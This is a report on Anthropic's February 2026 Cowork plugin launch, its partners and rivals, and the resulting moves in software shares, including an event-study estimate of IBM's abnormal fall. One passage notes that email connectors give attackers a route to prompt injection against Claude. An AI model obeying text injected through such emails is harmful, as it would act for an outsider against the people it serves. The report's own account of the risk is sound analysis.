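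The skill itself can also cause errors, and the published copy seems to contain one in its instructions for calculating EBITDA. This common measure of profit leaves out interest, tax, and the gradual write-down of assets (depreciation and amortisation). Analysts usually calculate it by adding depreciation and amortisation to operating income. The skill offers this method but also allows Claude to add them to gross profit, which does not deduct costs such as research, marketing and administration. The second method makes a company look much more profitable than it is.

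The skill's sample table has the same problem. It gives Microsoft a gross margin of 68.7% and an EBITDA margin of 78.4%, and Alphabet 57.9% and 68.4%, although gross margin should always be the larger of the two according to the skill's own checklist. An experienced analyst would probably notice the mistake, but a junior one who trusted the template might not, and everyone who used the file would be exposed to it.

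White told the keynote audience that Cowork delivers "polished, near final work", but Anthropic advises in its documentation that a qualified professional should always review the analysis before anyone bases a decision on it. For this kind of work, the reviewer also has to check the individual inputs, because a neat table can be based on a wrong number.

How much time the plugin saves will depend largely on how long such checking takes. The skill allots three to three and a half hours to the whole analysis, from layout to documentation, which looks like an estimate of how long a person would take. The largest share, 60 to 90 minutes, is for gathering the data. An analyst would save most of that time if checking only meant clicking through the sources of a dozen figures, but much less if each figure had to be looked up again.

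### From Excel to PowerPoint

On 24 February Anthropic introduced a link between its Claude add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint. It had released the PowerPoint add-in less than three weeks earlier, alongside Claude Opus 4.6. Until then, a user who moved from one program to the other had to explain the task to Claude again. With the link, Claude could carry context from the spreadsheet into the presentation.

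In the Alder example, Cowork would save the comparison as an Excel file. The analyst would open it alongside a PowerPoint presentation and ask Claude for a slide comparing the three competitors and giving Alder's estimated value. Claude could use the figures and the earlier discussion to decide what to put on the slide. The analyst could also have taught Claude the firm's slide layouts with another command from the core plugin, `/ppt-template`.

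Claude needed more human help to work across Excel and PowerPoint than headlines such as The Decoder's *Claude can now jump between Excel and PowerPoint on its own* implied. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Now Connects Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint Workflows*, Claude could work only with files that the user had already opened, and could not create, open or close files from the add-ins. The add-ins also kept no conversation history between sessions.

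Putting the $400 million estimate on a slide as well as in the spreadsheet creates one more place for errors. If the analyst later corrects Birch's revenue, the Excel formulas will update the spreadsheet, but the analyst still has to make sure the slide matches. Slides also leave out the comments that show where each figure came from, so people who see the final presentation are less likely to find a mistake than the person who checked the spreadsheet.

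Abdullahi also reported that activity across the two programs did not appear in the audit logs that Enterprise customers use to review what their staff have done. This mattered because banks and investment firms, the customers for half of the new plugins, often have to keep such records. From 11 March, Anthropic also let users run skills inside the two add-ins, according to its *Avanzamento di Claude per Excel e PowerPoint* (2026).

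### The new connectors

Anthropic also released connectors to more of the programs that offices already use:

| Kind of work | New connectors |
|---|---|
| Email, calendars and files | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive |
| Sales | Apollo, Clay, Outreach |
| Contracts and legal work | Docusign, LegalZoom, Harvey |
| Financial data | FactSet, MSCI |
| Websites and web traffic | WordPress, Similarweb |

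A few weeks earlier, several of these companies had seemed likely to be hurt by the plugins. LegalZoom and FactSet shares had fallen sharply in early February, and Harvey competed directly with Anthropic's legal plugin. All three now supplied something Claude could use.

The Google connectors probably had the widest use, because they reach the messages and documents where companies keep much of their everyday knowledge. They also bring in text from outside the company, since anyone can email an employee, and this gives attackers another route for the prompt injection that Anthropic had warned about in January.

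Most of the new connectors reach documents, messages and reference data, but not the systems in which a company records its orders, payments and stock. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions*, called the links to office software "a good first step" but thought the key step would be access to this transactional data. Customers could already connect January's accounting plugin to their main business systems, but they had to arrange the connection themselves.

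### Private marketplaces

On 24 February Anthropic also released the tools it had promised in January for sharing plugins across an organisation. The main one was the private plugin marketplace, a company's internal catalogue of approved plugins. Administrators choose which plugins to include and who can use each one, and they can install plugins for staff automatically.

An administrator could build a plugin from one of Anthropic's templates or from scratch. Either way, Claude would ask how the company works and adjust the skills, commands and connectors to fit. White said companies had asked for this tailoring: "not just Claude for legal, but Cowork for legal at your company". A law firm could, for example, take Anthropic's contract-review plugin, replace its general rules with the firm's own negotiating positions, and give the result to every lawyer.

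The release included some smaller changes for ordinary users. A new "Customize" menu put plugins, skills and connectors in one place. Slash commands could now open a form to fill in, so someone who wanted a report didn't have to know how to phrase the request. Companies could also add their branding to Cowork's home screen.

Anthropic has since added finer controls. By December 2026 an administrator could choose among four settings for each plugin, according to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*:

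- Required: every member has the plugin and cannot remove it.
- Installed by default: every member has it but can turn it off.
- Available to install: members can add it if they want it.
- Not available: members cannot see it.

Enterprise customers can choose different settings for different groups of staff. If someone belongs to two groups with conflicting settings, the more permissive one applies. For example, if an administrator hides a pay-analysis plugin from the sales team, a salesperson who is also in a group that has the plugin can still see it. Anthropic warns that these groups are not meant as a security barrier. To block a plugin reliably, an administrator has to make it unavailable to the whole company and then allow only the groups that need it.

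Staff cannot edit the plugins that their company manages, which keeps everyone on the same procedure and makes errors easier to correct. If a bank found the EBITDA problem in its comparison skill, an administrator could fix the file once and send the new version to every analyst. But the analysts would already have received the faulty version through the marketplace, so the quality of a company's plugins depends heavily on whoever reviews them before they go into the catalogue.

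### Tracking use and cost

Anthropic also added support in Cowork for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records of software activity. This let administrators track usage, costs and the tools Claude used, team by team.

Companies had a practical reason to want these records. Where they paid by usage, an agent working through a long task could cost far more than a chatbot answering one question. Companies could use the records to find departments that were running up large costs or had never opened a plugin their managers had requested. The records did not measure the quality of the work, so companies still needed people to check samples of it.

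Anthropic later added more detail, including which files Claude had read or changed and whether a person had approved each action or the system had allowed it automatically, according to the company's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*.

### What was still in testing

The launch included both finished and early features. Cowork was still a research preview, as Anthropic had confirmed on 10 February when it released the Windows version.

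| Part of the launch | Status on 24 February | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork | Research preview | All paid plans |
| New menu and forms for plugins | Available | All Cowork users |
| Branding, access settings and connector controls | Available | Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans |
| Plugins from a company's private GitHub repository | Private beta | Selected customers |
| Link between Excel and PowerPoint | Research preview | Paid plans, on Mac and Windows |

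The GitHub feature was for companies that keep their plugins in a private repository, which stores files online and records every change to them. A repository lets several people work on a plugin and go back to an earlier version if a change causes problems.

Anthropic gave the new administrative controls to customers on both Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, and the smaller Team plan, although TestingCatalog's *Anthropic upgrades Cowork and plugins on Claude for Enterprise* (2026) presented the new system as one for Enterprise. Anthropic was still testing Cowork when companies adopted the ten plugins in February, and announced its general availability only later. AI News Hub's *Anthropic Expands Claude Cowork With Enterprise Connectors and Plugins* (2026) wrongly described the launch as Cowork's shift from a research preview to a full enterprise product.

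## Anthropic's view that Claude works alongside existing software

Three weeks after shares fell on 3 February, Anthropic used its February launch to reassure software companies that it was not trying to replace them. Gold reported in *AI nerves are fraying. Anthropic keeps doubling down* that Scott White, who had presented the new features, described Anthropic as a platform rather than a product trying to own every workflow. White told Dastin and Seetharaman that the company supplied "infrastructure and intelligence", while its partners and customers would bring their business knowledge, expertise and trusted relationships.

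Anthropic argues that office work needs things an AI model does not provide. A law firm might want Claude to read a contract, but it also needs an up-to-date database of case law and a promise that its clients' documents will stay private. Thomson Reuters already sells such a database. Its chief executive, Steve Hasker, said at the event that customers of its legal assistant, CoCounsel, had an "ironclad guarantee" that their material would not turn up in the AI's output. Kate Jensen said partners like these had "the data and trusted relationships that make Claude work in the real world", VentureBeat reported. Anthropic would need years to build these for every industry, and it can earn money sooner by selling Claude to the companies that already have them.

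White also rejected the idea that Anthropic had caused the fall in software shares, calling it an overreach to connect the market's performance to any single product release, according to Bousquette (2026) in *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work*. Two weeks earlier, Paul Smith, who runs Anthropic's commercial business, had called the selling largely overblown, according to Deep News in *Anthropic Executive Takes Swipe at OpenAI's Spending and Advertising Approach*.

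White was right about the software sector as a whole, which had been falling for months before the plugins came out. Bousquette attributed another drop on 23 February partly to a widely read Citrini Research essay about a hypothetical future in which AI upends the economy. White's point is weaker for individual companies such as IBM, whose shares fell 13% that day after Anthropic published a blog post about using AI to modernise Cobol, an old programming language that runs on IBM's mainframes.

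### Data suppliers

Companies that sell financial data have the clearest reason to cooperate, because they still get paid when Claude fetches their data. LSEG's chief executive, David Schwimmer, told investors on 26 February that no one could access its data without an LSEG licence (*Q4 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

Schwimmer said that more than 60 financial institutions had connected to LSEG's data through MCP, with hundreds of users between them. Many of those users worked for existing customers but had never used LSEG's data. Hundreds of potential customers had also tried to reach the data through AI products without a licence, which gave LSEG's sales staff new leads.

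FactSet opened a similar service in December 2025 after a trial with 45 firms and more than 800 users, according to its announcement. On its results call for the quarter to February, FactSet reported over 120 active clients and said that data requests in March were running at three times February's level. These figures cover every AI system that connects to the service, not only Claude. The 120 clients were little more than 1% of FactSet's 9,101 clients, although some may be very large.

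The suppliers risk losing paid seats. Suppose a bank pays $10,000 a year for each of 100 analysts to use a data terminal. If Claude lets the bank manage with 70 terminals, the supplier loses $300,000 a year unless it can charge for the data Claude uses.

Both companies told investors that they could make up the difference. FactSet said that less than 20% of its subscription revenue depended directly on the number of seats. Goran Skoko, its chief revenue officer, expected usage charges to "more than compensate" for any customers who gave up its terminals. LSEG planned to add usage charges to its subscriptions over the next year or more. Schwimmer said that an agent tends to consume far more data than a person, and that any agent replacing a human trader would itself need a licence.

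Suppliers could also find it harder to keep their customers. Hubert Lam, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Schwimmer whether MCP would make it easier to switch between data providers. An analyst who has spent years learning one company's terminal has a reason to stay with it, but Claude can query any supplier that has a connector. Anthropic's skill for comparing companies already works with several of them.

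Schwimmer replied that prices were holding steady and that customers could not get some of LSEG's data anywhere else. About 90% of revenue in its data-feeds business came from proprietary data and services. This defence is good for a unique record of past trades but weaker for figures that several suppliers copy from the same company accounts.

Executives at both companies had a motive to sound confident because their shares had just fallen sharply. LSEG also cited £1.9 billion of long-term data agreements with large banks and asset managers, but those customers had signed in the last quarter of 2025, before the plugins existed. The calls show that the suppliers had chosen to work with AI developers and had a plan for getting paid, but it was too early to tell whether usage charges would replace the revenue from lost seats.

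### Software companies that build on Claude

Other partners buy Claude as a component of their own products. Salesforce uses Anthropic's models to help run AI features in Slack. Thomson Reuters has used Anthropic's toolkit for making agents to build part of CoCounsel, which has reached a million users. According to a summary of Anthropic's event, a company's lawyers used CoCounsel in a demonstration on 24 February, with Claude doing the reading and drafting, to compare an agreement with their standard template, draft alternative wording and check in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, that it would be enforceable.

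Constellation Research's *Anthropic vs. SaaS* calls Claude an "ingredient brand" in products like these and argues that such brands rarely destroy the companies that use them. (SaaS, software as a service, is software rented over the internet.) Anthropic earns money from CoCounsel without having to sell to each law firm itself.

| Company | What it gains | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
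| Data suppliers (LSEG, FactSet) | New users and charges for usage | Some paid seats, and direct contact with the people who use the data |
| Software companies (Salesforce, Thomson Reuters) | AI features without the cost of developing a leading model | Payments to Anthropic, and dependence on a possible competitor |
| Anthropic | Licensed data, specialist knowledge and easier access to cautious customers | The revenue from the data, and any exclusive hold on its partners |

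Partners can also help sell Claude. LSEG (2025) said it was working with customers of Workspace, its data terminal, to get them licensed access to Claude.

None of these partners had committed exclusively to Anthropic. LSEG offers the same data to licensed users of ChatGPT and Claude, according to its annual report. Hasker said that Thomson Reuters chose the best model for each purpose and based its products on its own content and expertise. The company was also developing its own legal model. Sridhar Masam, chief technology officer of the New York Stock Exchange, said companies were moving beyond the choice between buying and building software and now practised what he called "assembly", combining models and software from several suppliers with their own data and systems. Anthropic says customers will use Claude this way, but they can also replace Claude with another model.

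### Spotify, Novo Nordisk and Salesforce

Anthropic presented three customers at the event as evidence that Claude was already saving companies time. VentureBeat reported these figures:

| Customer | What it used Claude for | Results presented |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Updating old code across thousands of services | Up to 90% less engineering time; over 650 AI-generated code changes a month |
| Novo Nordisk | Writing regulatory documents for new medicines | From more than 10 weeks to 10 minutes per document; 95% fewer resources for verification checks |
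| Salesforce | Summaries and other AI features in Slack | 96% satisfaction; an estimated 97 minutes saved a week |

All the figures came from Anthropic or the customers, both of which had reason to present the projects as successes. None came with the most useful comparison, which is how long a similar team took to do the same work without Claude, including time spent checking and correcting the results.

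Spotify put Claude into a system its engineers already used every day, so they could start a large update by describing it in plain English. Spotify's *Let's Talk Agentic Development* describes how they can also call on the company's own agent, Honk, in the middle of a Slack conversation. "Up to 90%" is the best result, and the average could be much lower. Jensen also said that roughly half of all Spotify's updates now go through the system. It is unclear whether Claude wrote all of them or the system handled some in other ways.

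The most striking figure is the ten minutes reported for Novo Nordisk's system, NovoScribe. That can cover only the drafting, since people still have to check a document that regulators will rely on. Drafting also seems to have been only part of the job, because Novo's writers had averaged just over two reports a year, or about 25 weeks per report if they did nothing else. Removing ten weeks from that would be a large saving, but the whole process would still take months. Jensen said that medicines were reaching patients faster as a result, but gave no figure.

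Salesforce's 97 minutes, presumably per user, would be about 4% of a 40-hour week. That is more believable than a 90% saving, but it is an estimate, and Salesforce sells the product. The satisfaction score shows that people like tools such as Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, but they might like them even if the tools saved little time.

The three cases support Anthropic's claim that large companies build on Claude and keep their existing systems, but they provide little evidence about the ten new plugins. Spotify and Novo Nordisk had technical staff who built custom systems, and Salesforce added Claude to software it already sold, whereas an accountant using Cowork would install a ready-made plugin.

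### Competing with its own customers

The main objection to Anthropic's account is that the company sells its model to businesses such as Thomson Reuters while publishing tools for the same jobs as their products. SiliconANGLE (2026) argued that AI developers now "want the whole stack", from the model to the program that office workers open. In its view, the real contest was over the software that coordinates AI agents and decides which program handles each step. VentureBeat likewise concluded that Anthropic saw "no bright line" between enabling its partners and competing with them.

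White told Bousquette that he thought of Cowork as "sort of a front door for work", which gives this objection some force. If employees start every task in Cowork, Anthropic will deal with them daily while its partners supply data and services in the background. A customer might then hardly notice if one partner replaced another, or if Anthropic replaced both. White's promise not to own every workflow also leaves Anthropic free to own some.

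Anthropic has responded that the plugins are starting points for customers to adapt, and that Cowork makes other companies' software more useful. White said that people had been copying text between a chatbot and the programs they worked in, and that Claude could now work with those programs directly, which would help customers get more out of software they already paid for.

This reply is more convincing for some partners than for others. Anthropic would have to build and maintain a database of case law to replace Westlaw, so it has good reason to want paying partners like Thomson Reuters to stay in business. But it needed little more than the written instructions in its January plugin to compete with contract-review tools. Companies that own unique data or keep a customer's essential records are therefore in a stronger position than those, such as Harvey, that mainly sell a way to apply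 AI models to one profession.

Anthropic also gets paid whether a lawyer uses Claude through CoCounsel or through Cowork. If lawyers moved from CoCounsel to Cowork, Anthropic would lose little, while Thomson Reuters would lose customers. White's statements described what Anthropic intended in February and did not commit the company to staying out of any market.

### OpenAI's Frontier

OpenAI also sought more business customers that month. On 5 February it launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build, run and supervise AI agents. OpenAI (2026) explained that Frontier connects a company's databases, customer records and internal programs so that all its agents work from the same information. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, much like an employee's account, and managers can evaluate its work. The agents can come from OpenAI, another supplier or the company itself.

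Frontier's first customers included Uber, the insurer State Farm, and the software companies Oracle and Intuit. OpenAI sent engineers to work alongside customers' staff. At launch, it offered Frontier only to a limited set of customers, whereas anyone with a paid Claude plan could try Cowork.

On 23 February, the day before Anthropic's event, OpenAI announced multi-year agreements with four consulting firms. Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey would help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini would also connect Frontier to customers' data and systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026). Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said it chose consultants because they already had close relationships with the companies it wanted to reach, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances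 with four major consultancies*. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in the share of its revenue that came from businesses, at about 40% compared with about 80%.

The consultants also help to sell and install software from Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow. Those companies would not welcome the consultants promoting an alternative, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini to push its Frontier*. All four consulting firms had already made deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*.

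The two AI developers therefore differed mainly in how they reached customers. In February, OpenAI emphasised consultants and engineers who would redesign a company's work from the top, while Anthropic emphasised data and software partners and gave customers templates they could adapt. Some partners worked with both. Harvey and the sales-software company Clay had connectors to Claude and were also among the first six "Frontier Partners", which build products for OpenAI's platform.

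In public, OpenAI offered software companies much the same reassurance as Anthropic. In *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises to power apps*, Goldman (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said "we're not going to build everything ourselves" and that Frontier could help software companies reach large customers. Goldman noted that Salesforce and Microsoft were selling their own agents. Both companies were betting that customers would prefer agents inside their systems of record, the software that holds a company's authoritative data, to a general agent that works across all their software. Cowork also competed with those agents, so Salesforce was both a partner and a rival of Anthropic.

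Wallstreetcn's *Facing enterprise software giants* (2026) reports that OpenAI privately told investors it could replace products from Salesforce and Workday, and contrasts this with Anthropic's emphasis on cooperation. If the report is right, Simo's public assurance poorly reflected OpenAI's ambitions, and software companies had reason to judge Anthropic's similar promises by what it released next.

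## The view that AI agents will replace business software

Many investors who sold software shares in February expected AI agents to take over work that companies now do with products from Salesforce, Workday and similar firms, as OpenAI was reportedly promising in private. These investors could be right even if customers did not cancel their software outright, because suppliers would also lose revenue if customers employed fewer people, wrote more of their own programs or found it easier to change supplier.

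### Fewer workers, fewer licences

The simplest version of the argument starts from per-seat pricing. In a hypothetical example, a company pays for 1,000 seats at $100 a month each, then gives some of the work to agents and needs only 700 people to use the software.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 1,000 | 700 |
| Monthly price per seat | $100 | $100 |
| Supplier's yearly revenue | $1,200,000 | $840,000 |

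The supplier loses $360,000 a year, or 30% of its revenue from this customer. To make up the loss through prices alone, it would have to charge each remaining user about $143 a month.

The supplier can do little to prevent the cut. The customer saves far more on 300 salaries than on 300 licences, so a discount on the software would hardly affect its decision. If the supplier sells its own agents and they work well, they may even help the customer manage with fewer licences.

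Jonathan McMullan of Schroders had warned of this in early February. The fear returned in the autumn, and in November *市場憂慮 AI 代理人衝擊軟體業 Salesforce 股價挫跌或遭低估 16%* (林, 2026) gave it as the main reason for another sharp fall in Salesforce shares.

Such losses would appear late in a supplier's accounts, because customers often sign software contracts for a year or more and can usually reduce their seats only at renewal. Investors who accept the argument therefore have a reason to sell while revenue is still growing.

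### Building software in-house and changing supplier

Coding agents such as Claude Code also make it cheaper for companies to write their own software. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributes the selling from late January to April to fear that they would do so. A company that pays $1.2 million a year for a large package may use only a few of its features, and its engineers could try to reproduce only those.

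A customer that could build and run a replacement for $800,000 a year could instead ask its supplier to match that price. If the supplier agreed, it would keep the customer but lose a third of the revenue from the contract.

Once the program is written, however, someone has to fix faults, protect the data and update the software when laws change. A company might accept that work for a simple internal tool but not for its payroll. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat to software firms.

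Agents could also make suppliers easier to replace, a risk that Hubert Lam of Bank of America had raised about data providers. A salesperson who asks Claude to record a call or find a contract may hardly notice which program holds the information. Agents could also help move old records to a new supplier, which would remove another reason to stay with the current one.

Investors saw the Claude plugins as a step toward replacing business software. Thomas (2026), in *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, described them as Anthropic's perceived push to become "an application layer", meaning a supplier of the programs people use as well as the model behind them.

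### Systems of record and charges for use

Defenders of the software companies reply that agents need the data those companies hold. Before offering a customer a discount, for example, an agent must know who the customer is, what it has bought and what its contract allows. 林 reported that about 80% of the 500 largest American companies keep such information in Salesforce. On this view, charging per seat is only a way of collecting payment, and Salesforce could charge for computing or completed work instead.

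In the example above, the 300 lost seats were worth $30,000 a month. If the supplier charged $2 for each task an agent completed, it would need 15,000 tasks a month to replace that revenue, or 50 for each lost seat. A busy customer-service department could easily reach that number. But the supplier would have to pay for the computing power its agents use, so it would probably earn less profit than it did on seats. It would also have to compete with other developers' agents for the tasks.

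Software companies could also charge the remaining users more for software with AI built in. Salesforce charges 60% to 80% extra for the higher-end editions of its sales and service products, according to *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* (Lange, 2026). At those rates, between 375 and 500 of the 700 remaining users in the example would have to upgrade to make up for the revenue from the lost seats.

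Salesforce is far from that level. In the quarter to October, premium licences made up about 6% of the total for these two products. That share had grown by nearly 30% in one quarter, so premium licences could become important, but for now they would offset only a small part of a 30% cut in seats.

Salesforce has opened its software to outside agents. On 2 December it introduced ChatGPTforce, which lets people update their sales records by talking to ChatGPT. It had already introduced similar links with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Desiree Motamedi, who heads its product marketing, said customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls would carry over, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

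These links help keep Salesforce's records useful, even to people who never open its program. Whether they also protect its revenue depends on how much Salesforce can charge for access before customers move their data elsewhere. A customer database tied to billing, delivery and dozens of other programs is hard to move, even with an agent's help.

### The share moves of 20 to 24 February

Over three trading days in late February, investors reacted to several pieces of AI news and to some unrelated news.

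| Date | News | Share moves |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 February | Anthropic releases Claude Code Security | JFrog down nearly 25%, Okta over 9%, CrowdStrike nearly 8% |
| Sunday 22 February | Citrini Research publishes its scenario | Markets closed |
| Monday 23 February | Anthropic's Cobol post; new American tariffs | IBM down 13.2%; CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler about 11%; S&P 500 1% |
| Tuesday 24 February | Anthropic names its partners; Thomson Reuters reports a million CoCounsel users | Thomson Reuters up over 11%, IBM 3.5%, S&P software index 1.4% |

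Claude Code Security looks for weaknesses in a company's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. Anthropic offered it as a limited research preview to Team and Enterprise customers. Conventional scanners usually check code against a database of rules about known weaknesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026).

Of these firms, JFrog, which helps companies manage and check their software components, had the products most similar to the new tool, and its shares fell the most. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* called the market's reaction both accurate and overreaching. Competition is a weaker explanation for the other falls, because CrowdStrike mainly detects attacks on computers in use and Okta manages logins, and a code scanner does neither. A Barclays analyst said the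 selling "seems incongruent" and did not consider the tool a competitor to any company the bank covered, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026).

The selling continued on Monday. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* records falls of 11% at CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler, about 6% at Fortinet and Okta, 5% at SentinelOne and 3% at Palo Alto Networks. CrowdStrike lost about 18% of its value over the two days.

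By then investors also had *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) to consider. In this essay, written as if from June 2028, Citrini and Shah imagine that AI proves as capable as optimists expected and that this harms the economy. They describe mass layoffs of office workers, 10.2% unemployment and a 38% fall in the S&P 500. According to the summary in Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026), defaults on mortgages and on loans to companies owned by private equity firms make the slump worse.

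Citrini and Shah called this a scenario, not a prediction. Kawa's *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* likewise described it as exploring an extreme outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities disputed it with current economic data. For owners of software shares, though, the essay extended the argument about seats to the whole economy, since companies that lay off office workers need fewer licences.

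IBM had a more specific problem, because banks, insurers and governments run many important Cobol systems on its mainframes, and it also sells consulting. In a post on Monday, Anthropic said that updating such a system had once required "armies of consultants spending years mapping workflows". It said that Claude Code could automate much of this early analysis and that teams could finish the whole job in quarters instead of years.

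That could reduce IBM's consulting work and make it easier for customers to leave its mainframes. But a bank would still have to test the new code carefully before trusting it with customers' accounts, and it could run that code on an IBM machine.

### Separating IBM's fall from the market's

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a share's movement is specific to one company. They first measure how the share normally moves with an index, often over the previous year, and use this to calculate the return they would have expected on the day of the news:

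Expected return = α + β × the index's return

Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Beta (β) measures how strongly the share responds to the index. A share with a beta of 1.2 usually falls 1.2% when the index falls 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the index does not move, and it is usually close to zero.

IBM's abnormal return depends on the index used. The S&P 500 fell 1% on 23 February, according to WTOP (2026). With an alpha of zero and a beta of 1, IBM would also have fallen 1%, so its abnormal return against that index was −12.2%.

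Software shares did worse than the wider market that day, so a software index is a stricter comparison. The S&P software and services index touched a ten-month low. Even if it fell as far as it had on 5 February, when it lost 4.6%, most of IBM's fall would remain unexplained:

| Comparison | Index's fall | Beta | IBM's expected fall | IBM's abnormal fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, actual fall | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 12.2 points |
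| Software index, assumed fall | 4.6% | 1.0 | 4.6% | 8.6 points |
| Software index, assumed fall and higher beta | 4.6% | 1.5 | 6.9% | 6.3 points |

A full study would estimate beta from IBM's past prices and compare the abnormal fall with the share's usual unexplained movements. This fall is too large to be ordinary variation, so something specific to IBM, or to similar companies, must have moved the price. IBM had not fallen so far in one day since 18 October 2000, more than 6,000 trading days earlier.

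The Cobol post is the obvious explanation for the abnormal fall, but the calculation does not prove that it caused all of it. The Citrini scenario was also new to the market that Monday, and investors may have thought it especially bad for a company that sells consultants' time. A single index cannot account for that difference between IBM and a typical software company. Minute-by-minute prices would be better evidence because they would show whether the shares fell before the post appeared or when it did.

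Subtracting a software index's fall from IBM's can also understate the effect of Anthropic's post, because the post may have lowered the whole index by making investors nervous about every software company. IBM is in the S&P software and services index, so its fall also pulled the index down a little. A careful study would exclude IBM from the index or compare it with several similar companies.

Shares had also been falling for weeks, which may have made investors quicker to sell on bad news and quicker to buy afterwards. On Tuesday the market strategist Dennis Dick called software shares "just massively oversold" and thought some of the disruption was probably years away (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026, *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally*). That day IBM recovered almost a quarter of its 13% loss, which left it down about 10% over two days.

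### Did Anthropic's partners gain?

Tuesday's share price rises seem to give only limited support to Anthropic's view that it helps existing software companies. Shares in partners including LSEG, FactSet, Salesforce and Docusign rose between 0.4% and 5.3%, while the S&P software index rose 1.4% and the iShares software fund 2.4%. The weakest of these partners therefore did worse than software shares generally. If the partner with the largest gain normally moves in line with the S&P index, it rose about 4 points more than expected, and some of that may have been a rebound from earlier falls.

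Two other software companies announced separate partnerships with Anthropic that day. Intuit, which makes tax software, gained 2.8%, and Intapp gained 7.1%.

Thomson Reuters shares rose much more than the index, in their largest one-day gain since 2009. Reuters (2026) linked the rise mainly to the news that CoCounsel had reached a million users, and also mentioned Anthropic's announcement. An event study could subtract the 1.4% rise in software shares, but it could not show how much of the remaining gain of nearly 10 percentage points came from each piece of good news, because both came out on the same day.

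The rise did not reverse the earlier losses either. After a 16% fall, $100 of Thomson Reuters shares would be worth $84, and an 11% rise would bring that to about $93. This calculation excludes the further 5.6% fall on 5 February.

### Software shares after February

The rebound of 24 February did not last. Software shares reached their low for the year in April, began a sustained recovery in late June and fell again in the autumn.

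| Date in 2026 | Software shares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | S&P software index more than 26% below its late-January level | Jose |
| 6 October | The same index up 5% for the year, at its highest since November 2025 | Jose |
| 13 October | iShares software fund up 41% since April | Ehsan |
| 17 November | The same fund at its lowest in more than three months | 每日经济新闻 |

The 41% rise reported in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) is less dramatic than it sounds, because an investment that has lost 26% has to gain 35% to recover. It was still a strong reversal. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%.

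Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial told Jose that AI had been "more of an enabler" than a disruptor for many software companies. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said the predicted collapse had not come "anywhere near as fast" as some people on Wall Street expected.

The low of 17 November, reported by 每日经济新闻's *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%* (2026), shows that the worries had not gone away. The iShares fund closed down 3.3% that day, according to Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged*, while Salesforce lost 9.45%. If Salesforce is assumed to move one-for-one with the fund (a beta of 1), about 6 points of its loss were specific to the company.

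Even then, the cause was unclear. 林 blamed the fear of agents, but Silverman's *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* also cited reports of job cuts at Salesforce and a cyberattack involving some customers' data.

Share performance also varied widely between companies. By 6 October the security firms CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had all more than doubled in value since the start of the year. By 22 November ServiceNow had lost nearly 43%, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). Salesforce was down 30% by 4 December, and about half of that loss had come in the previous month.

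This pattern fits a narrower version of the replacement argument. Investors no longer treated AI as a threat to every software company, but they still worried about companies that depend heavily on selling per-user licenses for office workers.

### Sales at the affected companies

The security firms' results are the clearest evidence that investors misjudged a threat in February. CrowdStrike reported on 23 November that its quarterly revenue had risen 28.3% from a year earlier. It added 58% more annual recurring revenue than in the same quarter of 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

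In MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026), William Blair analyst Jonathan Ho said investors had stopped seeing security companies as "threatened" by AI and now saw them as essential for its adoption. Another analyst, Rustam Kanga, attributed the enthusiasm to the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which made investors think more about safeguards. Anthropic's products, which had helped push security shares down in February, therefore also helped raise them later.

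IBM's accounts are harder to interpret because mainframe revenue can fall even when customers aren't leaving. It fell 20% in the third quarter, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *IBM beats Q3 2026 estimates as Software drives revenue to $17.1 billion* (2026) attributed to the product cycle. Customers buy heavily when IBM releases a new mainframe and less as it ages.

A steeper fall than at the same stage of earlier cycles would be evidence that Claude was responsible. Even on Anthropic's optimistic timetable, a project begun in February would take several quarters, so October was early to look for lost customers. IBM (2026) reported faster revenue growth across the company, led by software and infrastructure.

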